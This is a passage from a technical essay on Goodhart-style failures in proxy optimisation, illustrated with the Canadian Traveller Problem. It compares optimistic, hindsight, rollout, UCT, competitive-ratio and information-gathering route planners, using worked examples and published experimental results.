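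El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 changes as selection gets stricter. With exponential errors, which have moderate tails, the goal rises and then stalls, at about 0.95 if the errors average 0.05. With power-law errors, which have heavier tails, the goal rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average without selection, so moderately strict selection gives a better result than very strict selection. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that trouble can begin once someone keeps less than about half of the options if the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, or less than about 14% if it is 0.99.

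Even there, the outcome is no worse than picking at random. As long as the error is independent of the true value, a better option is at least as likely to reach any required score as a worse one, so selection cannot favour bad options. Selection can do worse than chance only if large errors go with bad options. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, where the goal averages 1 without selection and can't fall below 0. When the required score is ten times the smallest possible error, the average goal among the selected options is about 0.01. In a version with a lighter tail it is about 0.001, so a light tail doesn't prevent the problem when errors and quality are linked in this way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give another example in which the goal falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

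Blocked routes have this link between error and quality because a closed stretch both lengthens the trip and makes the optimistic estimate wrong. The largest errors therefore tend to belong to the worst roads. In the two-road example with p = 0.99, the trip averages 30.8 for an optimistic agent, who tries the direct road, and 15 for one who takes the ring road. Choosing between the roads by coin toss would average 22.9. The coin toss does better than the optimistic agent whenever p exceeds 5/21.

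Searching more widely can then make the result worse. Suppose a planner compares three mapped roads, with lengths of 25, 18 and 15, and chooses the last. It then considers the direct road and switches to it, because the estimate is only 10. Its best estimate has improved from 15 to 10, but the average distance travelled has about doubled. The limit theorems do not apply directly, since no estimate can fall below the straight-line distance to the goal. But the result improves and then worsens in the same pattern as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case.

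Even when a proxy correlates highly with the goal, choosing the option with the best proxy score can lead to a poor result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a content recommender with a measure of user satisfaction that underestimated how habit-forming the content was. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The algorithm with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the best algorithm had a true score of 56,539. Optimising a proxy doesn't always end badly, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

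According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, we cannot locate in advance the point at which optimising a general-purpose AI system turns harmful. In the two-road example, though, anyone who knows p and the distance at which the blockage becomes visible can work out that point beforehand.

### Is this really Goodhart's law?

A sceptic could say that the planner has simply got a cost wrong. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a LessWrong post, raises this objection to regressional Goodhart. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but it is still a good measure if very tall players are better on average than fairly tall ones. The post would keep the name "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error that any imperfect measure produces. Hennessy and Goodhart use the term "Goodhart bias" more narrowly still, for the effects of manipulated data, which the road example does not involve.

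An ordinary mistake can still be a Goodhart problem in a wider sense. In a LessWrong post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz traces all such problems to mistaken beliefs about how an action, a goal and a measurement are connected. One type of mistake concerns randomness, and treating an uncertain road as certainly open seems to be of this type. Mateusz counts a case as a failure only if the agent, on learning what went wrong, would see that it should have acted differently. By that standard, the optimistic agent fails at p = 0.5 but not at p = 0.1, where it chooses correctly anyway.

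A simple mistake in the estimates does not explain why the error is so large on the route the planner chooses. Suppose there are 100 routes. The estimates are exact for 95 of them and 20 too low for the other five, which cross unseen ground. The average error is only 1, so a check of random routes would make the estimates look almost perfect. But if one of those five has the lowest estimate, the planner chooses it and the error is 20. The estimates stop being a good guide once the planner uses them to choose, which is close to Strathern's version of Goodhart's law. Anyone testing such a planner should therefore compare estimates with outcomes on the routes it picks, since a check of random routes would miss most of the problem.

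## What optimism costs when roads may be blocked

To calculate how much distance an optimistic agent wastes on average, we need a model in which each obstacle has some chance of being there. The standard model is the Canadian Traveller Problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in *Shortest paths without a map* (1991).

### The problem and its two versions

The traveller has a correct road map but can tell whether snow has closed a road only from one of its ends. The snow does not change during the trip, so whatever the traveller learns about a road stays true.

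In the adversarial version, an opponent decides which roads to close. The traveller wants to keep the distance driven within a small multiple of the shortest open route, whichever roads the opponent closes. In the probabilistic version, each road has a known chance of being closed, independently of the others, and the traveller wants to do well on average. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis average the ratio of the distance driven to the length of the shortest open route, while Eyerich and colleagues average the distance itself, as in the two-road example.

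### Why the best policy is hard to compute

In principle, a simple recursion solves the probabilistic version. Let s be the traveller's position together with everything the traveller knows about the roads, and let V(s) be the lowest possible average distance from there to the goal. Then

V(s) = the minimum, over possible next stops x, of [distance to x + average of V(s′)],

where s′ is the traveller's situation after seeing the roads at x. In the two-road example at p = 0.5, the agent at the 8-unit mark has 2 units left if the road is open and 23 if it is blocked, which averages 12.5. Driving there first therefore costs 8 + 12.5 = 20.5, and the ring road costs 15, so V at the start is 15.

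The problem is hard because the number of situations triples with each uncertain road added to the map. In 2010, Eyerich and colleagues knew of no exact solver that could handle more than 15 uncertain roads.

There are strong reasons to doubt that any method is fast on every map, even one that avoids listing all the situations. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that the adversarial version is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient method for it could be used to efficiently solve every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Fried, Shimony and colleagues (2012), in *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants*, proved the same for the probabilistic version, even when roads close independently. *StochSIPP* (2026) uses their result to show that planning among obstacles that come and go is also hard.

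Van Ee and Sitters (2018) note in *Approximation and complexity of multi-target graph search and the Canadian traveler problem* that, in general, the best policy has no compact description unless two classes of problems, which researchers believe to be different, overlap. Even if someone else computed the policy in advance, it could be too long for a traveller to store.

The problem is easy on maps whose routes meet only at the start and the goal, for which Nikolova and Karger gave an exact method in *Route Planning under Uncertainty* (2008). But van Ee and Sitters proved that it is NP-hard even on series-parallel maps, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side.

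They also studied snow that closes roads in groups. The traveller has a list of possible weather conditions, each with its own probability. An efficient method exists if the list is short, but the problem is NP-hard if the list can be long, even on maps with separate routes, where it is easy when roads close independently. Real obstacles often cluster, and *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields* points out that earlier work on correlated closures relied on a restrictive set of possibilities fixed in advance.

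### Four ways to estimate the rest of a trip

Eyerich and colleagues compared four approximate methods. In each, the traveller considers the goal and any place with something new to see, as long as roads known to be open lead there. For each of these places, the traveller adds the distance there to an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, then goes to the place with the lowest total. The methods differ in how they estimate the remaining distance.

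The optimistic policy bases its estimate on a single shortest-path calculation that treats every unseen road as open and does not use the probabilities that roads are blocked.

Hindsight optimisation replaces the best possible weather with a random sample of weathers:

1. Draw a weather by closing each unseen road with its own probability.
2. Discard the draw if it leaves no open route to the goal.
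3. Otherwise, find the shortest open route in that weather.
4. Repeat many times and average the lengths.

Each calculation is still an ordinary shortest-path problem. The weakness is in step 3, which gives the traveller perfect knowledge of the weather for the rest of the trip. The method is also called "averaging over clairvoyance".

Optimistic rollout changes step 3 by simulating a traveller who doesn't know the weather, follows the optimistic policy and replans after running into closed roads. The length of the whole trip goes into the average, so the estimate includes wasted driving, but it assumes that the traveller will follow the optimistic policy from the next stop onwards.

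UCT, which gives a bonus to seldom-tried options, also hides the weather (which roads are blocked) from the simulated traveler, but each simulated trip uses the results of earlier ones. Good options gradually receive most of the trips, so bad early choices affect the averages less and less. With enough trips, the averages approach those of the best policy.

UCT has no earlier results to guide its first simulated trips, so the simulated traveller wanders at random until it happens to reach the goal. Eyerich and colleagues therefore also tested a guided version, which starts as if it had already tried every option 20 times and each trip had been as short as the optimistic policy predicts. These imaginary trips point the search towards the goal. They make up half of an option's average after 20 simulated trips and only 1% after 1,980, so the simulated results eventually outweigh the optimistic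 guess.

### The order of the estimates

Write c(π, W) for the distance that policy π travels in weather W. Leave out weathers in which no route is open. With unlimited simulations, the four estimates at the start of the trip are:

| Method | Estimate | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic policy | minimum over W of the minimum over π of c(π, W) | best policy in the best weather |
| Hindsight optimisation | average over W of the minimum over π of c(π, W) | average of the best policy for each weather |
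| UCT | minimum over π of the average over W of c(π, W) | best policy on average |
| Optimistic rollout | average over W of c(optimist, W) | what the optimistic policy really costs |

Eyerich and colleagues prove that each estimate is at least as high as the one above it. An average over weathers cannot be lower than the figure for the best weather. A traveller who picks a policy after seeing the weather does at least as well as one who must pick it beforehand. The optimistic policy cannot beat the best policy on average.

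They also show that the ratio between any two of the four can be arbitrarily large on a suitable map. More computing time therefore does not always fix hindsight optimisation or optimistic rollout, because both can converge to the wrong value. UCT converges to the right one, but may need too many simulations to be practical.

### Three parts of the optimist's surprise

The ordering was meant for comparing algorithms, but it also divides up the gap between what the optimistic agent expects to pay and what it really pays. In the two-road example at p = 0.5, the best weather costs 10. A traveller who always knew the weather would pay 10 half the time and 15 the other half, which averages 12.5. The best policy without that knowledge is to take the ring road, for 15. The optimistic agent pays 20.5. Its surprise is

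20.5 − 10 = 2.5 + 2.5 + 5.5.

The first 2.5 is the cost of the snow, which even a perfectly informed traveller would have to pay.

The next 2.5 units come from not knowing whether the direct road is open. An agent that always takes the ring road drives 5 units farther than necessary whenever the direct road is open. Perfect information before departure would save it 2.5 units on average, so that information is worth at most 2.5 units to the agent. Partial information, for example from sensing distant roads, can save some of this distance.

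The remaining 5.5 is due to optimism itself. The agent could avoid it by using p, which it already knows, when it chooses a route.

The last two parts add up to the wasted trip described earlier, which averages 8 at p = 0.5. Taking the ring road avoids all 8 but gives up the 2.5 that a lucky guess would have saved.

The proportions change with p:

| p | Snow | Not knowing | Optimism | Total surprise |
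|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 13.9 | 18.9 |

At p = 0.2, the optimistic agent's estimate is 4.2 too low, but no planner with the same knowledge could do better. At p = 0.9, information is worth little, because a sensible agent takes the ring road anyway and is nearly always right. The optimistic agent still tries the direct road, which accounts for almost three quarters of its surprise. A large surprise alone therefore doesn't show that an agent planned badly. To judge its planning, we have to compare its costs with those of another policy that had the same information.

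### A map that defeats three of the methods

Hindsight optimisation and optimistic rollout both get the two-road example right. At p = 0.5, each estimates the direct road at 20.5 and the ring road at 15. Eyerich and colleagues constructed a more complicated map that exposes the weaknesses of both methods. It includes a junction described earlier, here called A, which is 20 from the start. From A, a guaranteed road of 70 leads to the goal, and a side road of 40 leads to a link that is almost certainly closed. The full map also has a guaranteed road of 100 straight from the start to the goal, and a junction B, 10 from the start. Three roads of length 60 lead from B to three separate links. Each of these links has length zero, connects to the goal and is open half the time.

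The methods score the three possible first moves as follows. The last column gives the lowest average cost a traveller can achieve after making each move.

| First move | Optimistic policy | Hindsight optimisation | Optimistic rollout | Really achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Junction A | 60 | 90 | 170 | 90 |
| Junction B | 70 | 75 | 190 | 110 |

The optimistic policy goes to A, tries the side road and pays 170.

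Hindsight optimisation avoids that trap but sends the traveller to B. At least one of the three links is open in seven weathers out of eight, and a clairvoyant traveller would drive straight to an open one, 60 further on. In the eighth weather, the clairvoyant traveller would go back and take the guaranteed road through A, a distance of 100 from B. The estimate is therefore 10 + 7/8 × 60 + 1/8 × 100 = 75. A real traveller at B doesn't know which link is open, and each wrong guess means driving 60 out and 60 back. At B, the method has to score each link separately. Each scores 125, compared with 100 for going back and through A, so the traveller turns round and drives 110 in total.

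Optimistic rollout makes the opposite error. The optimistic traveller it simulates always takes the side road at A, so it scores the move at 170, even though the real traveller could take the guaranteed road. It scores B even higher, so it chooses the road of 100.

With enough simulations, UCT skips the side road and goes through A, at a travel cost of 90. It is the only one of the four methods that finds the best policy here.

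The optimist's surprise on this map is 170 − 60 = 110. A traveller who always knew the weather would average 72.5, so the snow accounts for 12.5 of the surprise. Not knowing the weather accounts for another 17.5, and optimism for the remaining 80.

### How much optimism cost on random maps

A map built to mislead a method cannot show how often the method goes wrong. For that, Eyerich and colleagues generated 30 random road networks: ten each with 20, 50 and 100 locations. They gave each road a random length from 1 to 50 and its own chance of being closed, anywhere between 0 and 1. The start and the goal were at opposite ends. Each method drove every network 1,000 times, with 10,000 simulated trips per estimate for the methods that use simulation. (An earlier workshop version of the paper covered only the 20 smaller networks.) The average distances were:

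| Locations | Optimistic policy | Hindsight optimisation | Optimistic rollout | Unguided UCT | Guided UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 186.5 | 165.7 | 162.2 | 185.9 | 155.4 |
| 50 | 303.7 | 275.4 | 259.5 | 392.1 | 244.7 |
| 100 | 383.0 | 371.3 | 331.5 | 564.9 | 316.5 |

Guided UCT travelled 16.7% less than the optimistic policy on the small networks, 19.4% less on the medium ones and 17.4% less on the large ones. The reduction on individual maps ranged from about 5% to 32%.

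Nobody knows how far the best possible policy would travel on these maps, so we can't divide the optimist's surprise into its three parts exactly. But that policy would travel no farther than guided UCT does, so optimism accounts for at least 59 of the 303.7 units that the optimistic policy travelled on the medium networks.

Taking probabilities into account did not always help. Hindsight optimisation was better than the optimistic policy on average but worse on four of the ten large networks. Unguided UCT is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, but it travelled 29% further than the optimistic policy on the medium networks and 47% further on the large ones, because its simulated travellers spent too many of their 10,000 trips wandering. Guided UCT differs from it mainly in using the optimistic distance as a first guess. This suggests that the optimistic distance is very useful when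 later evidence can correct it, even though the optimistic policy is misled by relying on it.

In tests with different numbers of simulations on one medium network, about 100 were enough for every method except unguided UCT to beat the optimistic policy. With the full 10,000, guided UCT took about 0.3 seconds per decision on the small networks and 2.9 seconds on the large ones, while the optimistic policy took almost no time.

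A second experiment shows how much depends on the snow. It used 120 networks of 50 locations, designed for a variant in which the traveller can pay to sense roads from afar. All the roads in a network had the same chance of being closed:

| Chance that a road is closed | Optimistic policy | Guided UCT | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 155.2 | 155.5 | none |
| 0.3 | 216.9 | 211.4 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 298.9 | 278.5 | 6.8% |
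| 0.6 | 302.4 | 281.6 | 6.9% |

When one road in ten was closed, optimism did no measurable harm. Even at a closure probability of 0.5, the saving over the optimistic policy was only about a third of what it had been on the first set of medium networks. One likely reason is that the optimistic policy ignored less information here, because every road was equally likely to be closed. In the first experiment, some roads were almost certainly open and others almost certainly closed, and the policy treated them alike.

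In both experiments, the methods were given the correct probabilities and the roads closed independently. A planner with inaccurate probabilities would save less than these figures, and might save nothing.

### When an opponent closes the roads

A traveller who doesn't know how likely each road is to be blocked can still judge a strategy by its worst case. The strategy's competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio of the distance travelled to the length of the shortest open route. This ratio depends on how many roads can be closed, so most research assumes at most k closures. *The Canadian Traveller Problem* (Bar-Noy and Schieber, 1991) introduced this version.

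Suppose k + 1 separate routes of length 1 lead from the start to the goal. If the traveller follows a fixed rule, the opponent can predict the order in which the traveller will try the routes and close the first k at the far end, leaving only the last one open. The traveller then drives out and back along k routes and takes the last one to the goal, covering a total distance of 2k + 1. The shortest open route has length 1, so no fixed rule can guarantee a ratio below 2k + 1.

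A simple rule achieves it. The traveller tries the shortest route that might be open and, after every blockage, returns to the start before trying the next. The shortest open route is always among the candidates, so the traveller never tries a longer one. Each of at most k failures therefore adds at most twice the length of that route, and the final trip adds its length once. Westphal proved both halves of this result. Westover, Sheffield and Chang (2022), in *A Survey of Randomized Algorithms for the Canadian Traveller Problem*, call the rule Backtrack.

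The optimistic policy differs from Backtrack only in that, after a blockage, it plans from its current position instead of returning to the start. Its guarantee is far worse, even though this sounds more sensible. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2008) proved in *The canadian traveller problem and its competitive analysis* that the policy's competitive ratio is 2^(k+1) − 1 and that some maps produce this ratio.

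On their map, a safe road of length 10.1 leads from the start to the goal, and another road has length 10. The traveller takes the shorter road and finds it closed just before the goal. Going back and taking the safe road would now mean driving 20.1, but a new road of length 20 leads on from here. The traveller takes it, and it is also closed at the end. Going back would now mean driving 40.1, and another new road has length 40. When that one turns out to be closed too, the traveller has driven 70 and has no new road to try. Returning to the start and taking the safe road adds 80.1, for a total of 150.1, almost 15 times the length of the safe road. Each new road looks 0.1 shorter than the safe route, but each closure roughly doubles the length of that route from where the traveller is.

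| Closures | Backtrack | Optimistic policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 63 |
| 10 | 21 | 2,047 |

This exponential growth is consistent with the much milder bounds for D*, which depend on the number of cells. The roads in the trap double in length each time, so a grid would need about twice as many cells for each extra closure.

Xu and colleagues regard Backtrack as impractical and contrary to human nature, and propose a compromise called the comparison strategy. After a blockage, the traveller continues from the current position if the remaining distance is no longer than the shortest route from the start, and otherwise returns to the start. On the map above, the remaining distance is 20 and the safe road from the start is only 10.1, so the traveller turns back at the first closure and travels 30.1 in total. The comparison strategy has the same guarantee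 as Backtrack, 2k + 1, but avoids many pointless returns.

Choosing a route by these guarantees can make trips longer on average when closures are rare. In the two-road example, an agent that tries the direct road travels at most 31/15, or 2.07, times the shortest open route. An agent that takes the ring road travels at most 15/10, or 1.5, times as far. The ring road therefore has the better worst-case ratio even at p = 0.01, where trying the direct road averages only 10.21, compared with 15 for the ring road. Choosing by worst-case ratio ignores p, just as the free-space assumption does, but leads to too much caution rather than too much optimism.

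### Choosing at random

A traveller who picks routes at random does better on average, provided the opponent has to close the roads beforehand. With k + 1 equal routes, only one of them open, the traveller tries any particular closed route before the open one with probability 1/2. Each closed route adds an average of 1/2 × 2 = 1 to the ratio, so the expected ratio is k + 1 instead of 2k + 1. Westphal proved that no random strategy can guarantee a lower expected ratio.

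If the routes have different lengths, the traveller should favour the shorter ones without always choosing them. For two routes, one of which may be closed at the far end, Westover and colleagues calculate that the traveller should try the first with probability c₂²/(c₁² + c₂²), where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths. With lengths of 10 and 15, the traveller starts with the shorter route 69% of the time. The expected ratio is then 1.92 whichever route is closed, compared with a worst case of 2.33 for always starting with the shorter one.

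Extending this to many routes was difficult. Bender and Westphal published a strategy meant to reach k + 1 on any map with separate routes, but Shiri and Salman found a flaw in it, described in *On the randomized online strategies for the k-Canadian traveler problem* (2019). If the routes have lengths 1, 1, 4 and 6 and the third turns out to be closed, the formula no longer gives valid probabilities for the remaining routes. Shiri and Salman's corrected strategy groups routes of similar length and does reach k + 1.

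Routes on most maps share roads, and the best known guarantee for those maps is weaker. Demaine, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating the Canadian Traveller Problem with Online Randomization*, developed a strategy with an expected ratio of about 1.71k + 1. Each time the traveller leaves the start, it usually takes the shortest route that might be open, but sometimes it explores a random selection of routes up to about 41% longer. With ten possible closures, the guarantee is 18.1, compared with 21 for Backtrack and a theoretical limit of 11. As of 2022, Westover and colleagues knew of no proof that the limit is reachable on general maps. *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* (2023) cites a proof that strategies without memory have a ratio of at least about 2k, so they cannot get close to the limit.

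### Maps with better guarantees

The trap of k + 1 separate routes can't occur on every map, so some kinds of map allow much better guarantees. Beaudou, Bergé and colleagues (2024), in *The Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted and arbitrarily weighted outerplanar graphs*, studied maps that can be drawn with no roads crossing and every place on the outer edge. If all the roads on such a map have the same length, there is a strategy with a ratio of 9, however many roads are closed.

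The outer edge gives the traveller two ways round to the goal. The strategy is to explore one side for 1 step, go back, explore the other for 2, then the first for 4, doubling each time, with extra rules for roads that connect the two sides. The worst case is a goal just beyond a turning point. Suppose the traveller turned round after 1,024 steps, one short of the goal. Before the traveller tries that side again, the trips out and back take 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048) = 8,190 steps. The last trip takes 1,025, for a total of 9,215, or almost exactly nine times the distance to the goal. Nine is also the best possible ratio in the cow-path problem, an old puzzle about searching for something at an unknown distance in one of two directions.

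The result depends on equal road lengths. Beaudou and colleagues prove that if the lengths can vary freely, the ratio for any fixed rule must grow at least as fast as log k / log log k, so no constant can bound it.

City streets look more like a grid. Xu and colleagues argued that this makes optimism reasonable for drivers, since a parallel street is usually only slightly longer. They showed that the optimistic policy's ratio on a rectangular grid is at most 3 if there are fewer closures than blocks between the start and the goal in each direction, and close to 1 if there are very few closures.

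Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko (2026), in *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids*, give an example without that limit, in which the goal is 3 blocks east. After one block, the traveller finds the ways east and south closed and goes north to use the next street. That street is closed too, as is the one after it, but at every corner going one more block north still looks like the shortest way. With 100 closures, the traveller covers 201 blocks, although a detour to the south would have taken 5 blocks in total. With k closures, the ratio of the optimistic policy on square grids is therefore at least about 0.4k.

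Chernyshev and colleagues' own strategy gives the traveller a limited distance budget that doubles each round, so the traveller cannot go on in one direction indefinitely. Its ratio grows only in proportion to √k, and they prove that no fixed rule can do better. The ratio stays this low because, on a grid, the opponent has to close about N side streets to turn a street into a dead end N blocks long. With k closures, the opponent can therefore make only about √k dead ends of length √k. If the grid has a large hole, or streets of very different lengths, the opponent gets long dead ends without using up closures, and no fixed rule can guarantee a ratio below 2k − 1.

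## Looking before committing to a route

A traveller in the Canadian Traveller Problem learns whether a road is blocked only by reaching one of its ends. Many real agents can find out sooner, for example by calling for a road report, climbing a hill or sending a drone ahead. The value of information is how much learning a fact before choosing a route lowers the expected cost of the trip. Looking first is worthwhile if this value exceeds the cost of looking.

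### What a look is worth

In the two-road example, an agent that knows the state of the direct road before it leaves averages 10 + 5p per trip. Without that knowledge, it should try the direct road when p is below the break-even value of 0.24, for an average of 10 + 21p, so looking first saves 16p. Above 0.24, it should take the ring road for a total of 15, so looking first saves 5 − 5p. The saving peaks at about 3.8 at the break-even value. If looking adds 2 to the trip, the agent should look first when p is between 0.125 and 0.6.

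More generally, if the blockage becomes visible d units along the direct road and the other road has length L, a look is worth 2dp or (L − 10)(1 − p), whichever is smaller. An agent that would have tried the direct road saves an average of 2dp by not having to travel to the blockage and back. An agent that would have gone round saves an average of (L − 10)(1 − p) by taking the direct road when it is open.

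| Blockage shows after | Length of other road | Highest value of a look | Reached at p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 3.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 15 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 30 | 8.9 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 11 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

Looking is most useful when the agent would otherwise discover the blockage late and have a long way back, and when the other routes are poor. If another road is almost as short, even a perfect report is worth less than 1.

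An unreliable report can be worthless. At p = 0.5, a report that is right 80% of the time leaves a 20% chance of a blockage after good news. The agent then tries the direct road, which averages 14.2. After bad news it takes the ring road for 15, so the report saves 0.4 on average. If the report is right only 75% of the time, the chance of a blockage after good news is 25%, which is above break-even, so the agent takes the ring road whether the news is good or bad.

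Free information never raises the expected loss of an agent that uses it properly. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, which Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*. An agent that looks first can pick the best option for each possible result, while an agent that doesn't look has to pick one option for all of them, so its average loss can't be lower. Skyrms traces the idea to unpublished notes by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

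According to Skyrms, the gain is zero only if every result would lead to the same choice or the agent is already certain of the result. The optimistic agent plans as if it were certain. It expects a total of 10 with or without a report, so it would not accept even 0.01 more to get one. Yet a report would save it 16p at every p, more than it would save a sensible agent. At p = 0.9, the saving is 14.4 for the optimistic agent and 0.5 for the sensible one.

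The proof also assumes that looking leaves the world unchanged. Skyrms recalls a film in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check.

### Paying to sense a distant road

*Canadian Traveler Problem with Remote Sensing* (Bnaya, Felner and Shimony, 2009) studies a traveller that can pay to learn the state of any road from afar. The traveller plans under the free-space assumption, but before each move it estimates the value of checking each unseen road on its route. It checks a road if the value exceeds the price, and replans if the road is closed.

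The simpler of their two estimates assumes that all other unseen roads are open. In their example, a route of length 8 reaches a doubtful road at its halfway point, after 4 units. A safe road of length 12 leads to the goal from the start, and another of the same length leads there from the halfway point. If the doubtful road is blocked half the time, the trip averages 12 units without looking and 10 with looking first. Looking saves 2 units on average, so the traveller looks if doing so is equivalent to 1 unit of travel. The other estimate comes from simulating optimistic trips with roads randomly open or blocked.

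Bnaya and colleagues tested these methods on random networks of 50 places, where each road had a 0.5 probability of being closed and each look counted as 5 units of driving. A traveller that never looked drove 318 units on average. One that checked its whole route before setting off drove 188, but its looks added 254, for a total of 442. A traveller using the simpler estimate looked far less often, and its total was 296.

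The order of checks also matters, because one blocked road rules out a route. Bnaya and colleagues prove that, on a route that shares no roads with others, the traveller should first check the road with the highest chance of being blocked per unit of effort. A road that is 30% likely to be blocked and takes 1 unit of effort to check comes before one that is 60% likely and takes 3. In a test where the effort of checking depended on distance, this order cut the average effort of the traveller that checked everything from 194 to 103.

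Eyerich and colleagues used the same set of networks in their second experiment, described earlier, to test methods that never look. Total costs at a price of 5 per look, relative to the optimistic policy without looks, were:

| Method | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always look | +30% | +33% | +39% | +30% |
| Look if worthwhile, simple estimate | 0% | 0% | −7% | +3% |
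| Look if worthwhile, simulated estimate | +1% | −5% | −2% | −6% |
| Guided UCT, never looks | 0% | −3% | −7% | −7% |

Guided UCT, the simulation method that did best in their other tests, was competitive with travellers that could buy information, probably because those travellers used the probabilities only to decide whether to look. If they didn't look, they followed the optimistic route, however likely it was to be blocked. In the example with the route of 8, suppose the doubtful road is blocked with probability 0.9. The simple estimate values a look at 3.6 because it compares looking with taking the doubtful road without looking. But the traveller could instead take the safe road for 12 without looking. Looking first averages 11.6, so it saves only 0.4 on average.

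Bnaya and colleagues' simulated estimate saved 16% at p = 0.5 and 20% at p = 0.6, while guided UCT saved at most 7%. This comparison covers only one penalty for looking, 0.04 per unit of distance to the road.

Fried and colleagues proved that choosing optimally which looks to take is NP-hard, even on maps whose routes meet only at the start and the goal, where the problem without sensing is easy. A single vantage point may show several doubtful roads, so the traveller may have to find the smallest set of places from which it can see them all.

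### Travelling to a better view

A robot can also detour to a place with a good view. *Active Sensing for Motion Planning in Uncertain Environments via Mutual Information Policies* (MacDonald and Smith, 2017) starts from a list of possible maps, each with a probability. For each useful observation, the method adds the distance to the viewpoint, a penalty for making the observation, and the average distance from there to the goal. It combines this total with the entropy that would remain, a measure of the robot's uncertainty about which map is right. The robot stops looking once a route it knows to be open is no longer than any of these totals.

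The most informative look isn't always the best one. In one example, a robot has to deliver a package and there are three possible maps, with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The goal is unreachable on the third. Place A is 2 away, and there the robot learns which map is right, but the goal is another 7 away on the first map and 5 on the second. Place B is 4 away, and there the robot learns only whether the goal is reachable, but if it is, the robot has 3 left to go. The average distance traveled is 7.3 if the robot goes to A first and 6.7 if it goes to B first.

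One version of MacDonald and Smith's method multiplies the total distance by the remaining uncertainty. The product is zero at A, so this version chooses A over B. Another version adds the two, with a weight on uncertainty, and chooses B if that weight is small enough. On small random grids, the multiplying version stayed within 63% of the lowest possible cost, and the adding version stayed within 10% after they tuned the weight.

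They also simulated a factory with 48 places and 34,561 possible maps. The multiplying version beat an optimistic planner, which took the shortest possible route and replanned, by between almost nothing (50.0 against 50.1) and 23% (23.3 against 30.2), depending on the delivery. A planner that took the route most likely to be open did worse than the optimistic planner on all four deliveries.

Good's result can fail if the robot responds badly to what it sees. MacDonald and Smith tested their method with up to 5% of the links on the true map changed, so the true map might not match any on the robot's list. A robot that observed all the neighbouring links at once had higher costs than one that checked them one at a time. The first robot found the errors sooner, stopped using its list and went back to optimistic planning.

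The number of maps is also a practical problem, because it doubles with each place that may independently be blocked. With 24 such places there are almost 17 million maps, and Lee and Ornik estimated that the method would take about 100 hours per run.

### Rewarding a route for what it shows

Lee and Ornik's own method needs neither a list of maps nor blockage probabilities. It scores each candidate route as

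λ × observation reward − travel cost,

where λ is a number that the user sets. To get the reward, the planner first estimates which links matter:

1. Find the shortest route, treating unseen links as open.
2. Pick four random points on it and make four copies of the map, each with an imaginary obstacle at one of the points.
3. Find the shortest route on each copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new route until there are four levels below the first.

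This produces up to 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 routes. Every obstacle forces a change because it lies on the current shortest route, whereas obstacles scattered at random would often miss it. The utility of a link is the share of routes at each level that use it, averaged over the five levels. A link used only by the first route gets 0.2, and one used only by a single route at the bottom level gets less than 0.001.

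The observation reward of a route is the total utility of the links it would bring into view for the first time. A route's score is λ times this reward, minus the route's length. With λ = 3, a route of length 22 that reveals links with a total utility of 4 scores 12 − 22 = −10. A route of length 26 that reveals a total utility of 6 scores 18 − 26 = −8, so the planner prefers it despite the extra 4 units. The planner samples a new set of candidates in the same way, follows the one with the highest score, and repeats this when it sees a blockage on its route. At λ = 0, it behaves like the optimistic policy.

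The reward is another proxy for the value of information. It measures how much relevant ground comes into view, rather than how much shorter the trip becomes. It also does not depend on p, so the user has to raise λ when blockages are likely and detours are long.

On the plateau map described earlier, climbing onto a plateau costs 3 instead of 1 and reveals every link on and around it. Lee and Ornik's planner averaged a cost of 36.00 there, compared with 43.75 for the optimistic planner and 34.00 for MacDonald and Smith's, which was much slower. Lee and Ornik's took only 94 milliseconds, and its cost had a standard deviation of 6, compared with 16 for the optimistic planner.

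Lee and Ornik then varied the blockage probability p on a plateau map with 18 possible blockages. The optimistic planner's average trip length rose from 22.00 with no blockages to 30.10 at p = 0.1 and 45.11 at p = 0.5. With λ = 3, the averages were 22.00, 29.98 and 40.98, so looking made almost no difference when blockages were rare and shortened trips by 9% when they were common. With λ = 10, trips were slightly longer than the optimistic planner's at p = 0.1.

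The gains were much smaller on maps that a program had generated. Over about 29,000 runs with each planner, the average fell only from 43.39 to 42.61, or less than 2%:

| Maps | Optimistic planner | With λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 4 or 5 plateaus | 43.99 | 42.58 |
| More possible blockages | 44.29 | 43.13 |
| Blockage probability 0.4 instead of 0.5 | 42.25 | 41.68 |
| Six plateaus | 42.39 | 43.91 |

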